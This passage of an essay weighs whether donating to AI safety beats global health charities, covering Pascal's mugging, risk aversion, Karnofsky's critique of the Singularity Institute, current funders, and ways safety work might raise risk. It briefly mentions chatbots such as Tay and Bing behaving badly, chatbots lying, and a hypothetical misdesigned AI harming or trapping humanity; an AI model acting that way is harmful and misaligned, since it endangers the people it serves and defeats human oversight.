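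Karnofsky said he trusted his intuitions more than the mathematics. Amodei, commenting on the post, thought expected value might be the right goal but that writing down probabilities and payoffs is often a poor way to pursue it, because the numbers are too hard to compute. I think a donor can accept Amodei's point without accepting the bell curve. A price of $125 a life that depends on an invented *f* deserves a large discount, but any formula for the size of that discount requires a prior that somebody has to choose.

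### The effect of one gift

Advocates of AI safety often reply that their case does not depend on tiny probabilities. According to *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, MIRI had thoroughly rejected the argument from tiny probabilities years before Matthews attacked it. MIRI's leaders thought a catastrophe was likely.

But P can be large while the effect of one gift is tiny. In the worked example with P at 10%, a $1,000 gift has only a one in a billion chance of preventing extinction. The example assumes that the effect of funding grows smoothly with the amount given. In practice it may grow in steps, but that makes little difference to the average effect of a gift. If a charity hires a researcher for every $200,000 it raises, a $1,000 gift usually pays for nobody, but it has a 1 in 200 chance of providing the last of the money needed for a hire.

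The philosopher Nick Beckstead discussed the same odds with Karnofsky in the comments on GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010). A vote in an American swing state has roughly a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, yet few people would call voting Pascal's mugging. Beckstead thought cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would matter more than a good election result. By the same reasoning, a 1 in 10 million chance of achieving that cut, which amounts to a 1 in a billion chance of preventing extinction, would be worth paying for.

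Karnofsky agreed that a low probability alone doesn't make an argument a Pascal's mugging. He would pay to avert a one in a billion chance of a billion deaths if he had high confidence in the figures. He used the term for cases where he had no sense of the probability, only a story without serious evidence. Beckstead answered that people can often set a lower limit without knowing the exact odds. For instance, he didn't know how likely the copper market was to do very well in 30 years, but he would say at least 1 in 1,000. Karnofsky replied that he couldn't comfortably put SI's chance of success above any threshold.

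Karnofsky's distinction is a good one, and it leaves the $1,000 gift somewhere between voting and Pascal's mugging. Political scientists can estimate the chance of a tied election from polls and past results, and somebody always wins. Nobody has comparable evidence for *f*. Even if the invented 1% is right, the $1 billion has a 999 in 1,000 chance of changing nothing. Beckstead conceded that many other people vote, whereas few work on existential risk.

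The odds are at least easier to think about for a combined effort. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) describes the reasoning of Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who announced immediately after receiving a Fields Medal that he was leaving research to work on AI safety. He reasons that if mathematicians can together reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. One chance in a thousand is far higher than the chance that a mugger's promise is true. But the 0.1% is an assumption, and a skeptic can reasonably ask why it isn't 0.0001%.

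A donor who counts only people now alive has some protection against Pascal's muggers, because nobody can offer to save more than 8 billion lives. A one-in-a-quadrillion chance of saving them all is worth less than a hundred-thousandth of a life. She loses that protection if she also counts future people and 10⁵² lives are at stake. Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes a stranger in a pub who wants Pascal to buy him a pint and appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future instead of magic. The stranger argues that everyday actions might, with some infinitesimal probability, affect the fate of humanity. If buying the pint had even a 10⁻⁴⁰ chance of saving 10⁵² lives, its expected value would be a trillion lives.

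### Ignoring small chances, limiting value, or paying the mugger

Some philosophers would ignore probabilities below a certain level. Bradley Monton defends this in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), and the 18th-century naturalist Buffon proposed a cutoff of 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 will die within a day. Buffon's cutoff would rule out the $1,000 gift. A cutoff of one in a quadrillion would rule out Bostrom's mugger but not the gift. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* looks for a principled way to set the level and acknowledges that some arbitrariness remains.

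The result also depends on how people group their choices. If a million donors each give $1,000 and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of making a difference, then under Buffon's rule none of them should give, even though their combined chance is one in 1,000, well above his cutoff. The result depends on how finely people divide outcomes too, since any possible event can happen in many slightly different ways, each unlikely enough to ignore.

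Another response is to put an upper limit on value. If no outcome can be worth more than a trillion lives, a one in 10 quadrillion chance of the best possible outcome is worth a ten-thousandth of a life, which is too little to justify paying the mugger. The gift keeps nearly all its value, because 8 billion is far below the limit. But if total value were already near the limit, people would have to treat the next billion happy lives as worth almost nothing. How much a life counts would also depend on how many other good lives the universe contains, so a donor might need to know how many happy people lived in ancient Egypt before deciding where to give.

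Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) defends the view that, for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, a gamble with that probability of winning a large enough prize is better than the certain benefit. A series of reasonable choices leads to this view, even though it sounds crazy. The series starts with saving one life for certain. Each step reduces the probability by 1% of its current value and multiplies the number of lives by ten, which seems like an improvement. After about 2,060 steps, the chance of success is one in a billion and the prize is 10²⁰⁶⁰ lives. Anyone who still prefers to save one life for certain must either reject one of the steps, though each looks as good as the last, or deny that a series of improvements leads to something better.

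Accepting fanaticism avoids those problems, but it means paying the mugger, or at least having no general reason to refuse him. It may also make expected value useless. If the possible prizes grow faster than their probabilities shrink, the expected value of every action may grow without limit, and then it can't rank nets against AI safety or anything else. But a donor who counts only the living can use expected value without choosing between these uncomfortable options. For her, the question is again whether one in a billion is close to the true probability.

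### Donors who dislike risk

A donor might instead accept both the small probabilities and the large values but still prefer safer bets. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, has examined how risk aversion should affect the choice between causes. It distinguishes a donor who dislikes bad outcomes for the world from one who dislikes the risk that her own gift will achieve nothing.

The distinction can reverse which gift looks better. A simple model of caution squares the probability of the better outcome before multiplying it by the number of lives saved. In the worked example, $1 billion given to AI safety has a 0.1% chance of saving 8 billion people. Squaring 0.1% gives one in a million, so the gift counts as saving only 8,000 lives. The same money spent on nets still counts as saving 200,000, because their effect is nearly certain and squaring barely changes the figure. A donor who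 wants to be confident of making a difference should therefore buy nets.

A donor can also apply the same caution to the fate of the world. Her gift raises humanity's chance of survival from 90% to 90.1%. The squares of these probabilities differ by about 0.18 percentage points, and 0.18% of 8 billion is 14.4 million lives, compared with 8 million on ordinary expected value. A donor who especially wants to avoid the worst outcome should therefore value AI safety more than a donor who is indifferent to risk does. This attitude seems better for someone who cares about the people she might save, since they gain nothing from her being confident that she saved them.

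The argument that risk aversion favors funding AI safety assumes that extinction is the worst outcome. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, points out that efforts to secure a long happy future also increase the chance of a long miserable one. Suppose extinction is worth 0, and survival has a 70% chance of leading to a future worth 100 and a 30% chance of leading to one worth −100. The expected value of survival is then 40. A cautious donor who gives the good future less weight, by squaring its probability to get 49%, would value survival at −100 + 0.49 × 200, or −2, and slightly prefer extinction. If she thought the chance of a good future was 80%, she would value survival at +28 and prefer it. For donors who care about the far future, risk aversion can therefore count for or against funding AI safety, depending on how confident they are that the future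 will be good.

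## Whether a donation can lower the risk

A danger can be both likely and terrible and still be a poor target for a donor, because nothing she can buy would reduce it. In *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, Kruel made this point about P6, his premise that SI can solve friendly AI. Suppose that unfriendly AI has a 60% chance of wiping out humanity, some other danger has a 10% chance, and the loss V is the same in both cases. If a gift has a chance A of solving the AI problem and the same gift has a chance B of solving the other, the two uses are worth

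0.6 × A × V and 0.1 × B × V

so the AI gift is better only if A is more than a sixth of B. If the money would have a 12% chance of removing the smaller danger, it needs more than a 2% chance of removing the larger one.

A and B correspond to f in the formula. Kruel gave no value for either, but he thought people could easily underestimate the complexity of friendly AI by enough to cancel a tenfold advantage in the stakes. He is right that "AI is the biggest danger" does not by itself imply "AI is the best place to give".

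He states in a single line P9, the claim that it makes sense to support SI now, but this claim raises further doubts. Even a competent charity working on a solvable problem may already have all the money it can use, or may do more with the money later, when researchers know what sort of AI they are dealing with. Karnofsky investigated such doubts about SI in far more detail.

### Karnofsky's assessment of SI

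In June 2010, after several people had asked GiveWell about SI, Karnofsky wrote on its blog that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off. But he didn't think SI offered donors a strong opportunity to do good. In the comments he said that to persuade him, a project would need a greater expected effect on human survival than everyday good works, which leave people richer and more capable of handling any danger. The effect would also have to be large enough that giving wasn't a case of Pascal's mugging. He had discussed many ideas for reducing existential risk and wasn't convinced that any of them met both conditions. It also bothered him that the usual arguments would sound equally good whatever the facts about the world, the project or its staff.

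In a 2012 post, Karnofsky criticized both the Singularity Institute's (SI's) theory and SI itself. He thought it more than 90% likely that SI's idea of friendly AI would turn out to be irrelevant, unimportant or meaningless, and he compared some of SI's work to designing Facebook before the Internet was in use. Even if SI built what it believed to be a friendly AI, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument for its safety, he put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

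Together these figures imply that SI's theory had less than a 1% chance of saving humanity, even if SI finished it. But SI's budget was so small that even a low chance could justify a donation. Its budget for 2009 was $541,080, and twenty years at that rate would cost about $11 million. If P is 10% and the finished theory removed 1% of it, SI would save 8 million expected lives for about $1.35 each. So Karnofsky's doubts about the theory were not enough to reject a donation on expected value. He also had to doubt that SI would ever produce the theory or think that SI might do harm, and he held both views.

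He listed several properties of SI that he associated with ineffective organizations:

- It had published an enormous amount of argument without clearly answering his basic objections.
- It had few impressive endorsements. Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil supported it, but their public statements gave him the impression that they disagreed with its views.
- It had passed up chances to test its abilities, for example by developing a product that outsiders would pay for.
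- Its staff and supporters seemed to think themselves unusually rational, though they had no achievements to match. He thought this led them to dismiss critics and to hire people who already agreed with them.
- Much of the staff's time went to blogging, popular books and rationality training, and little to AI or the theory of making it safe.
- Someone had stolen $118,803 from it, more than a fifth of the year's budget.

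The lack of tests is the most serious problem for anyone trying to estimate f. Karnofsky thought charities generally lack "feedback loops", in which people try something, see how it goes, adjust and try again. A charity that hands out bed nets can visit the villages and find out whether people sleep under them, but SI's main product would get its first real test only when someone switched on a machine that could end the world.

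Karnofsky said he would have been very wary of the Singularity Institute (SI) even if he had fully accepted its mission and knew of no rival. People judge a new venture's prospects by the organizations they have heard of, most of which did well.

He concluded that withholding money was probably better for SI's own mission than donating. Supporters could instead put the money in a donor-advised fund, an account from which donors recommend grants to charities later, and include "existential risk" in its name. SI and any future rivals would then know that money was available to whoever earned it. He did not want to cut SI off completely, but he found the case for giving it some funding stronger than the case for maintaining its current level.

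### SI's reply

After reading a draft, Muehlhauser said that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct, especially about SI's past competence, or wrong for reasons that SI had never clearly explained. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, he wrote that before September 2011 SI had no strategic plan, no list of its research problems and no working donor database, and that it ignored its accountant's recommendations. SI had since fixed or begun to fix all of this. Three or four people now regularly checked the bank accounts, and SI expected to publish more peer-reviewed work in 2012 than in all previous years combined. When Muehlhauser became executive director and phoned SI's advisers, most told him that nobody from SI had ever asked for their advice.

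A colleague argued that none of this could have happened if donors had waited to see improvements before giving. Muehlhauser disagreed, saying that many of the changes had cost almost nothing and that some came straight from a beginner's guide to running a nonprofit. The colleague replied that the people who made the changes, including Muehlhauser, cost money. That is true, but SI had been receiving donations for about eleven years before it hired him.

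In a longer reply, Muehlhauser defended the time SI spent attracting supporters. He said SI had to find at least a few million dollars a year and some exceptional mathematicians for a serious research team. He also said that an organization thinking about events 30 years away couldn't expect quick feedback. He thought reforming SI would be easier than building a replacement, and that reform needed funding.

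Karnofsky answered that a broader mission calls for stronger proof of competence because it gives donors much less to check. A charity that works on one mathematical problem can promise results by a certain date, and donors can compare it with others trying to solve the problem. Donors to a charity that aims to reduce AI risk in general, and is currently building a community, have to place more trust in its staff. Muehlhauser had offered three main achievements: Yudkowsky's essays on rationality, his Harry Potter fan fiction, which had attracted mathematicians and computer scientists, and an annual conference. Karnofsky had enjoyed all three but didn't think they were enough. He added that Muehlhauser, in arguing for putting AI first, had considered how much good a solution would do but not how likely a donor was to help bring one about.

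### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

By 2016 Karnofsky was making AI a major priority at Open Philanthropy. He gave his reasons briefly in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) and at length in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. The most important reason concerned experts. In 2012 he had assumed that every important topic has experts, and that if they ignored SI they must have good reasons. He guessed that they ignored it because of the distinction he himself had drawn between tools and agents.

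Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and got to know more people in AI. Their colleagues seemed mostly uninterested in the danger or afraid of looking unserious, but had no particular argument against it. In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the risks of advanced AI. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and thought it made the Singularity Institute's case more clearly than the institute had. He expected AI researchers to ignore it or criticize it harshly, but it got a lot of favorable attention, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that matching a machine's goals to human values was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak and saw no AI researcher use his argument about tools. After reports from a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico, he stopped believing that experts were keeping strong counterarguments to themselves.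 He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise.

He had also come to demand less feedback. Open Philanthropy had looked into 100 claimed successes in the history of philanthropy, and many of the impressive ones seemed to have involved little trial and error. Bell Labs had produced great value from long-term bets with little competition or accountability. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham had reasoned from simple premises to views far ahead of his time, such as the abolition of slavery and equal rights for women.

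A skeptic may find the history unconvincing, because Bentham is famous partly for having been right, and few people remember the reformers whose simple logic led them to nonsense. Karnofsky was aware of this bias. He had looked for famous scientists who were badly wrong outside their own subjects and found fewer than he expected, but he was still looking at people who had become famous by being right about something. He also said that his reasons for changing his mind were far from conclusive and that readers who still held his old view were not necessarily unreasonable.

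Karnofsky's three criteria correspond roughly to the formula. Importance is P × V, while neglectedness and tractability are reasons to expect a high f for each dollar. He rated AI extremely high on importance, high on neglectedness and only reasonable on tractability, which had long been his biggest reservation. Transformative AI might be more than 100 years away, in which case work on its dangers could easily be futile.

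He became more hopeful because he now thought such AI might arrive soon enough for research on existing methods to be relevant to it. It also helped that people in the field had described problems researchers could start on at once, such as how to design a system that detects when its situation differs from its training. Even if the research came to nothing, funding it would increase the number of people who understood the subject. Open Philanthropy had asked 35 AI researchers for their views, deliberately including likely critics, and spoken to 25. It met fewer strong skeptics than it expected, though a few prominent researchers who might have been highly skeptical declined to talk.

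Karnofsky did not give a number for f. He saw "a reasonable amount of potential" in the work and thought the cause was important enough for that to justify funding it. His reasoning is similar in form to the argument he had rejected in 2012, that a tiny chance of success justifies a donation when the goal is so important. But he now had positive reasons to think the chance wasn't tiny.

When he reversed his position, he answered some of his 2012 objections much better than others. He no longer treated the lack of endorsements as strong evidence against SI's ideas, and he thought tool AI was more likely to prove infeasible than he had before. Of SI itself, by then called MIRI, he said only that it had improved and had dealt with some of his criticisms. He credited effective altruists with drawing attention to the risk, but thought it was too early to judge the long-run effect of most of their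 work. The lack of feedback remained, but he had decided that a project could succeed without feedback, though he still believed that effective altruists gave it too little weight. He still considered supporting GiveWell's top charities "highly defensible" for people with little time.

The change was also smaller than it looks. In 2012 Karnofsky had already called existential risk a relatively promising cause and advised donors to save their money for better organizations. Open Philanthropy was in a similar position to the fund he had proposed, and it had the staff to look for those organizations or help create them. A donor deciding whether to give $1,000 to a particular charity can't interview 25 researchers first, and Karnofsky's questions from 2012 are still good ones for her to ask.

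### Who pays for AI safety now

Nobody has a reliable total for spending on AI safety. Longterm Wiki, a reference site that partly relies on AI to check its claims, puts spending on AI safety by the grantmaker Coefficient Giving at about $46 million in 2023, and it rose to about $50 million in 2024. The site's page *Coefficient Giving* credits the grantmaker with $336 million for AI safety since 2014, or about 60% of the funding from outside the AI companies. That implies roughly $560 million from all such funders. If these figures are even roughly right, the $1 billion in the worked example is nearly twice what all outside funders spent over about a decade.

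Spending has probably risen a lot since then. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient Giving supports Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, with a $36 million grant. That is almost three-quarters of the 2024 total. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* warns that its figures are often best guesses and may count some money twice, because funders sometimes give through one another. According to the bulletin, Coefficient Giving reportedly gave about $1 billion to all causes in 2025, but some of its AI safety grants are not public.

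The other funders are smaller. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $34 million in grants in 2025, 86% of it for AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. Longterm Wiki's *Longview Philanthropy* reports that Longview, which advises very rich donors, has directed more than $89 million to AI risk since 2018, though Coefficient Giving provides most of Longview's own funding. AI companies also pay for some outside research. In February 2026 OpenAI gave $7.5 million to a fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute, bringing the total to more than £27 million, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

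AI companies' founders and staff may give far more than any of these sums. Anthropic's founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, though the pledge is not legally binding. In February 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Longterm Wiki estimated that donors connected with the company and sympathetic to effective altruism would give $27 billion to $76 billion, after allowing for broken pledges and other risks. The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI, a stake worth some $220 billion at the company's March valuation, but it also has other interests, including the life sciences. Stan describes Coefficient Giving's "next $40bn a year" as dependent on two stock market listings. That would be about 40 times what it gave to all causes in 2025, so donors can't count on it.

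Chen (2026) notes in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Anthropic has since gone public. He also asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted relayed Claude's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. The older funders are exposed to such a crash too. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main backers, put an Anthropic stake worth an estimated $500 million into a nonprofit vehicle. A slump in AI could therefore shrink most of the field's funding at once, though it might also mean that dangerous AI was further off and the money less urgent.

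The more the field has already spent, the lower f should be for the next dollar. Suppose, for illustration, that every doubling of total spending removes 10% of the remaining risk. If the field has spent $1 billion so far, the next billion removes 10% of the risk. If it has spent $10 billion, the next billion removes 1.4%, and if it has spent $100 billion, 0.15%. With P at 10%, the cost of saving a life rises from $12.50 in the first case to about $830 in the last. So tens of billions of dollars in new funding would not by itself make AI safety a worse buy than nets, but it would remove most of the advantage AI safety had from being neglected.

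### Whether small donors still add anything

A $1,000 donation may still help in a field that expects billions, because so far the money hasn't reached everyone who could use it. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, thezvi (2025) describes recommending grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in three different years. thezvi struggled to find applicants worth supporting in 2021 but found plenty in 2024, and in 2025 many good organizations were outgrowing what the fund could give them. Small projects may also have to wait for money. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a fund that makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects is in a "transitional period" that may delay its payments.

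On the other hand, the biggest funder seems to be short of things to fund. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* appeals for people to start ambitious AI safety projects and says there are critical problems "that no one owns". If founders are scarcer than money, another $1,000 will not produce another founder. It could still help an organization that large funders have overlooked, and thezvi encourages donors to back their own judgment about obscure or hard-to-assess groups. But thezvi admits to not having had time to seriously investigate every promising applicant, despite working more hours than the fund required. A small donor who hasn't met the people involved is unlikely to do better.

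A gift that keeps a good research group going until the new money arrives may achieve more than the same gift made afterwards. If the new money never arrives, because share prices fall or people break their pledges, donors whose savings don't depend on AI companies will be even more useful. Either possibility is a reason to think a small gift adds something to the field's work, but the donor still needs to know how much that work reduces the risk.

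### Where estimates of f come from

AI safety charities have produced real results. Redwood Research helped investigate the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, so the public did not have to rely on OpenAI's account alone. MATS, a training program for researchers, has more than 100 participants a year, and Longterm Wiki reports that 78% of the program's alumni work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. But these results are far from enough to estimate f. Some of the alumni would have entered the field anyway. An investigation lowers the chance of extinction only if a company or government acts on it and that action prevents a disaster that would otherwise have happened. After more than a decade of its own grants, Coefficient Giving still says on the *Project Tailwind* page that the world is not ready for transformative AI.

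Published cost-effectiveness calculations often fill this gap with an assumption. Shulman and Thornley cautiously assume that their $400 billion package would remove 5.4% of a decade's risk, though they think 27% is more likely. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that $250 billion would remove 1% of the biological risk. Dividing each assumed reduction by its cost gives the fraction of risk removed per $1 billion, which can be used to calculate the P at which AI safety would match GiveWell at $5,000 a life.

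| Source of the assumption | f per $1 billion | Break-even P |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 1% | 0.25% |
| Shulman and Thornley, larger effect | 0.07% | 3.7% |
| Shulman and Thornley, smaller effect | 0.014% | 18.5% |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie | 0.004% | 62.5% |

The invented 1% is 15 to 250 times as large as these published assumptions. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI safety, because most of the spending is on other dangers and both programs are so large that their first billion would probably achieve much more than their average billion. Still, a donor who uses a published assumption instead of the invented one may need to think AI catastrophe is quite likely before she gives.

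The next table gives the cost per expected life saved for three values of P, with f varied by a factor of 100 in each direction. The lowest value of P is the superforecasters' median.

| f per $1 billion | P = 0.38% | P = 1% | P = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $330,000 | $125,000 | $12,500 |
| 0.1% | $33,000 | $12,500 | $1,250 |
| 1% | $3,300 | $1,250 | $125 |
| 10% | $330 | $125 | $12.50 |
| 100% | $33 | $12.50 | $1.25 |

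GiveWell's charities are more cost-effective at all three values of P in the top row, and less cost-effective at all three in the bottom two rows. But the last row applies only if $1 billion would eliminate the risk, which hardly anyone believes. The invented 1% can be too low by at most a factor of 100, but it could be too high by a factor of a million, or have the wrong sign if the work does harm.

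A donor who is unsure of f should use its mean, as she should for P. Suppose she gives a 90% chance to 0.01% and a 10% chance to 1%. The mean is about 0.11%, so the break-even P is 2.3%, far below the 25% she would need if she were certain that f was 0.01%. Nearly all of the expected benefit comes from the 10% chance that f is 1%, so she most needs evidence about how likely that is. A charity's list of publications, trainees and investigations can provide that evidence only if she also has some idea of how such things prevent a catastrophe.

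## Whether funding AI safety does harm or displaces better giving

A gift has an f of zero if it achieves nothing, and a negative f if the work it funds makes a catastrophe more likely. Critics also complain that AI safety takes attention and money from better causes, which would be a loss even if the work did some good.

### How safety work could raise the risk

P7, one of two premises about harm in Kruel's *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, is that SI does not increase the risk from AI. Kruel pointed out that anyone trying to design a safe AI has to think about AI in general, and may find solutions that make every kind of AI easier to build. He also doubted that SI could keep its findings from spies, intruders or disloyal staff.

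P8 is that SI does not cause something worse than extinction. An AI that ignored people might kill them, but one designed to care about them could, through a design mistake, keep them alive in misery forever. SI's staff might also use their power over the future selfishly. If such outcomes are possible, V is no longer the most that humanity can lose. A project that cuts the chance of extinction by one percentage point but adds a 0.1-point chance of something ten times as bad has an expected value of zero. Kruel estimated neither figure. His worry applies mainly to plans to hand the future to a single machine, and much less to research such as detecting when a chatbot lies.

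In 2012 Karnofsky went further and said that accepting SI's arguments would increase the risk of catastrophe. He thought SI encouraged people to build agents, and that tools were safer than agents, even those built with the best safety theory one could reasonably hope for. A careful developer who trusted the theory might switch on an agent they would otherwise have thought too dangerous. But the theory could mislead only careful developers, because reckless ones would ignore it. Companies later built agents for commercial reasons, so it's hard to blame SI's theory for that.

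### The OpenAI grant

Karnofsky's own organization, Open Philanthropy, later made the grant that critics most often cite as harmful. In March 2017 it recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a nonprofit that worked mostly on advancing the state of the art in AI. *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains that the main benefit would come not from the money but from a partnership in which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on the outcome than organizations that worked only on reducing risk. The page also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers who advised Open Philanthropy, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

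In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, the blogger Benjamin Hoffman (2017) wrote that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all its other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the money didn't matter much to OpenAI, it must be offering the board seat in return for Open Philanthropy's endorsement. An endorsement can do harm even when the money is trivial, for example by persuading safety-minded researchers to take jobs that speed up AI.

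In *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised the possibility that the grant to OpenAI had done harm. Karnofsky agreed that faster progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and was probably more concerned about the dangers than the company that would have existed in its place. He said much of the grant's purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions.

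The harm also depends on what OpenAI would have done without the $30 million. In the discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter who had looked through correspondence from the time and talked to Karnofsky saw practically no chance that OpenAI, founded in 2015, would have failed to start. The commenter thought it more likely that OpenAI would have raised its next round before 2019 or that its other funders would have given more.

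Another commenter compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million each, where perhaps 1% of the balls are breakthroughs. On those figures, a $30 million grant would give OpenAI a 26% chance of at least one breakthrough if it had no other money. If it already had $300 million, the grant would raise its chance only from 95.1% to 96.4%. OpenAI's original funders had promised up to $1 billion, so the grant probably made little difference to how fast it advanced, provided that OpenAI could actually have drawn on that money.

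This defense also weakens the case for the grant. According to the first commenter, Sam Altman's attitude was that Open Philanthropy was welcome to join but that it was fine if it didn't. An organization that can easily do without a donor's money has little reason to take the donor's advice. The commenter said Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety, but admitted it is hard to show what a board member changes. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days. If the dismissal had lasted, critics might now think $30 million was a low price for a board seat, but the board turned out to have much less control than its formal powers implied.

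### Safety techniques that make AI more useful

Safety-minded people have also helped build the leading AI systems. Amodei later co-founded Anthropic, and Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and further training rewards the first model for answers the second rates highly. The method makes a chatbot more pleasant to use and less likely to insult users or help them commit crimes.

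In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), Michael Nielsen calls practical AI safety work "extremely accelerationist". He compares it to the mechanism that controls when a nuclear bomb goes off, which makes each bomb safer to own but the world more dangerous, because nobody would build bombs that exploded at random. Nielsen thinks few people would have paid attention to ChatGPT if it had behaved as badly as Tay, an earlier Microsoft chatbot. Instead, safety techniques made AI attractive to customers, investors and governments. He concludes that most concrete safety work also makes AI more capable, and that funders who treat the two as separate can make bad decisions.

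Nielsen says he is torn about practical work on AI safety. Researchers who test their ideas on real systems find out when they are wrong, feedback that Karnofsky had found missing at SI. But Nielsen describes a dilemma for anyone who takes the danger seriously, since refusing to do practical work may give up the best chance of making AI safe, while doing it may bring dangerous AI sooner.

In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano and a critic tried to work out how much RLHF had sped up AI development. The critic guessed that ChatGPT had caused about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and credited at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. Christiano replied that training on examples of good dialogue would have worked nearly as well, and that other researchers would have adopted RLHF anyway. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had apparently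 been trained by the next best method and behaved so badly that he considered it commercially unviable.

Christiano and the critic came closer to agreement once they had defined their terms. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano estimated that OpenAI would have delayed AGI by 1 to 4 weeks if it hadn't released ChatGPT. The critic put the delay closer to 8 to 16 weeks, arguing that the extra money was aimed more directly at AGI and that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft.

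Losing even a few weeks of preparation could matter compared with the gift in the worked example. Suppose that each extra year of preparation would remove a twentieth of the risk, another invented figure. Losing one week would then add about 0.1% to the risk, which at the invented f of 1% cancels a tenth of what $1 billion achieves. Losing 16 weeks would add about 1.5%, which cancels more than all of it. But the calculation should also include RLHF's benefits, and a more visible danger can prompt an earlier response. One participant suggested that sudden breakthroughs might make the public more willing to support regulation.

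Christiano's defense has the same weakness as the defense of the grant. If others would have developed RLHF anyway, its inventors did little harm but also deserve little credit for making chatbots safer. Christiano thought the better argument for harm was that safety-minded people had helped train large language models in the first place. Those people can answer, as Karnofsky did about OpenAI, that less careful people would have taken their place. That may be true of any one researcher, but is less convincing for a whole company, because a new competitor also gives existing companies a reason to hurry.

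### Laws that might backfire

Some donations pay for campaigns to restrict AI, which could do harm even if they succeed. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and "likely to increase" existential risk. They left the argument for a later essay, but restrictions could plausibly have this effect. If the law allowed only a few companies to build advanced AI, everyone would depend on those companies' systems. A flaw in one system could then affect the whole economy, and outside researchers would have fewer chances to find it.

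Nielsen accepts that open access to AI can spread power in a healthier way for a while, but he thinks that in the longer term AI will give people too much power, and that sharing it more widely will make this worse. Safety features don't help much once anyone can modify a system. For example, users of the image generator Stable Diffusion quickly learned to make it produce fake pornography of real people. Who is right depends largely on whether wider access helps attackers more than defenders, which may differ between areas such as hacking and biological weapons.

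This uncertainty matters even to a donor who thinks restrictions are more likely to reduce the risk than raise it. Suppose a campaign has a 1% chance of getting a law passed, and the law would cut the risk by 10%. The campaign then removes 0.1% of the risk on average. If the law instead has a 55% chance of cutting the risk by 10% and a 45% chance of raising it by 10%, the campaign removes only 0.01% on average, a tenth as much.

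### The distraction argument

Other critics think the harm comes from talking about extinction at all. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, notes that discussion of extinction risk had by then reached the White House and 10 Downing Street. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru called such talk a diversion by the same people who put money into AI companies. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted attention to go to known problems such as misinformation, biased systems and loss of privacy. Thorstad also worries that the subject distracts from present harms.

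Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument as follows:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
   - Technology executives dominate debates about AI policy, while asking to regulate themselves.
   - AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
   - Politicians concentrate on laws about future AI.
2. If the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harm that AI does today.
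3. Therefore it distracts from the harm that AI does today.

They doubt nearly every part of this. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than warnings about extinction. Executives have dominated policy debates in many industries, and those in tobacco and energy usually played down the risks. AI companies still respond to present harms that damage their brands. Google, for instance, took an image generator offline in 2024 after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. California's governor signed several bills about deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk.

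Swoboda and colleagues dispute the second premise, arguing that attention to one kind of risk needn't reduce attention to another, and may even increase it. They allow that some conflict is possible. Removing biased material from training data, for example, may do nothing to prevent a takeover by AI. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about existential risk, but readers can check their case without relying on their judgment.

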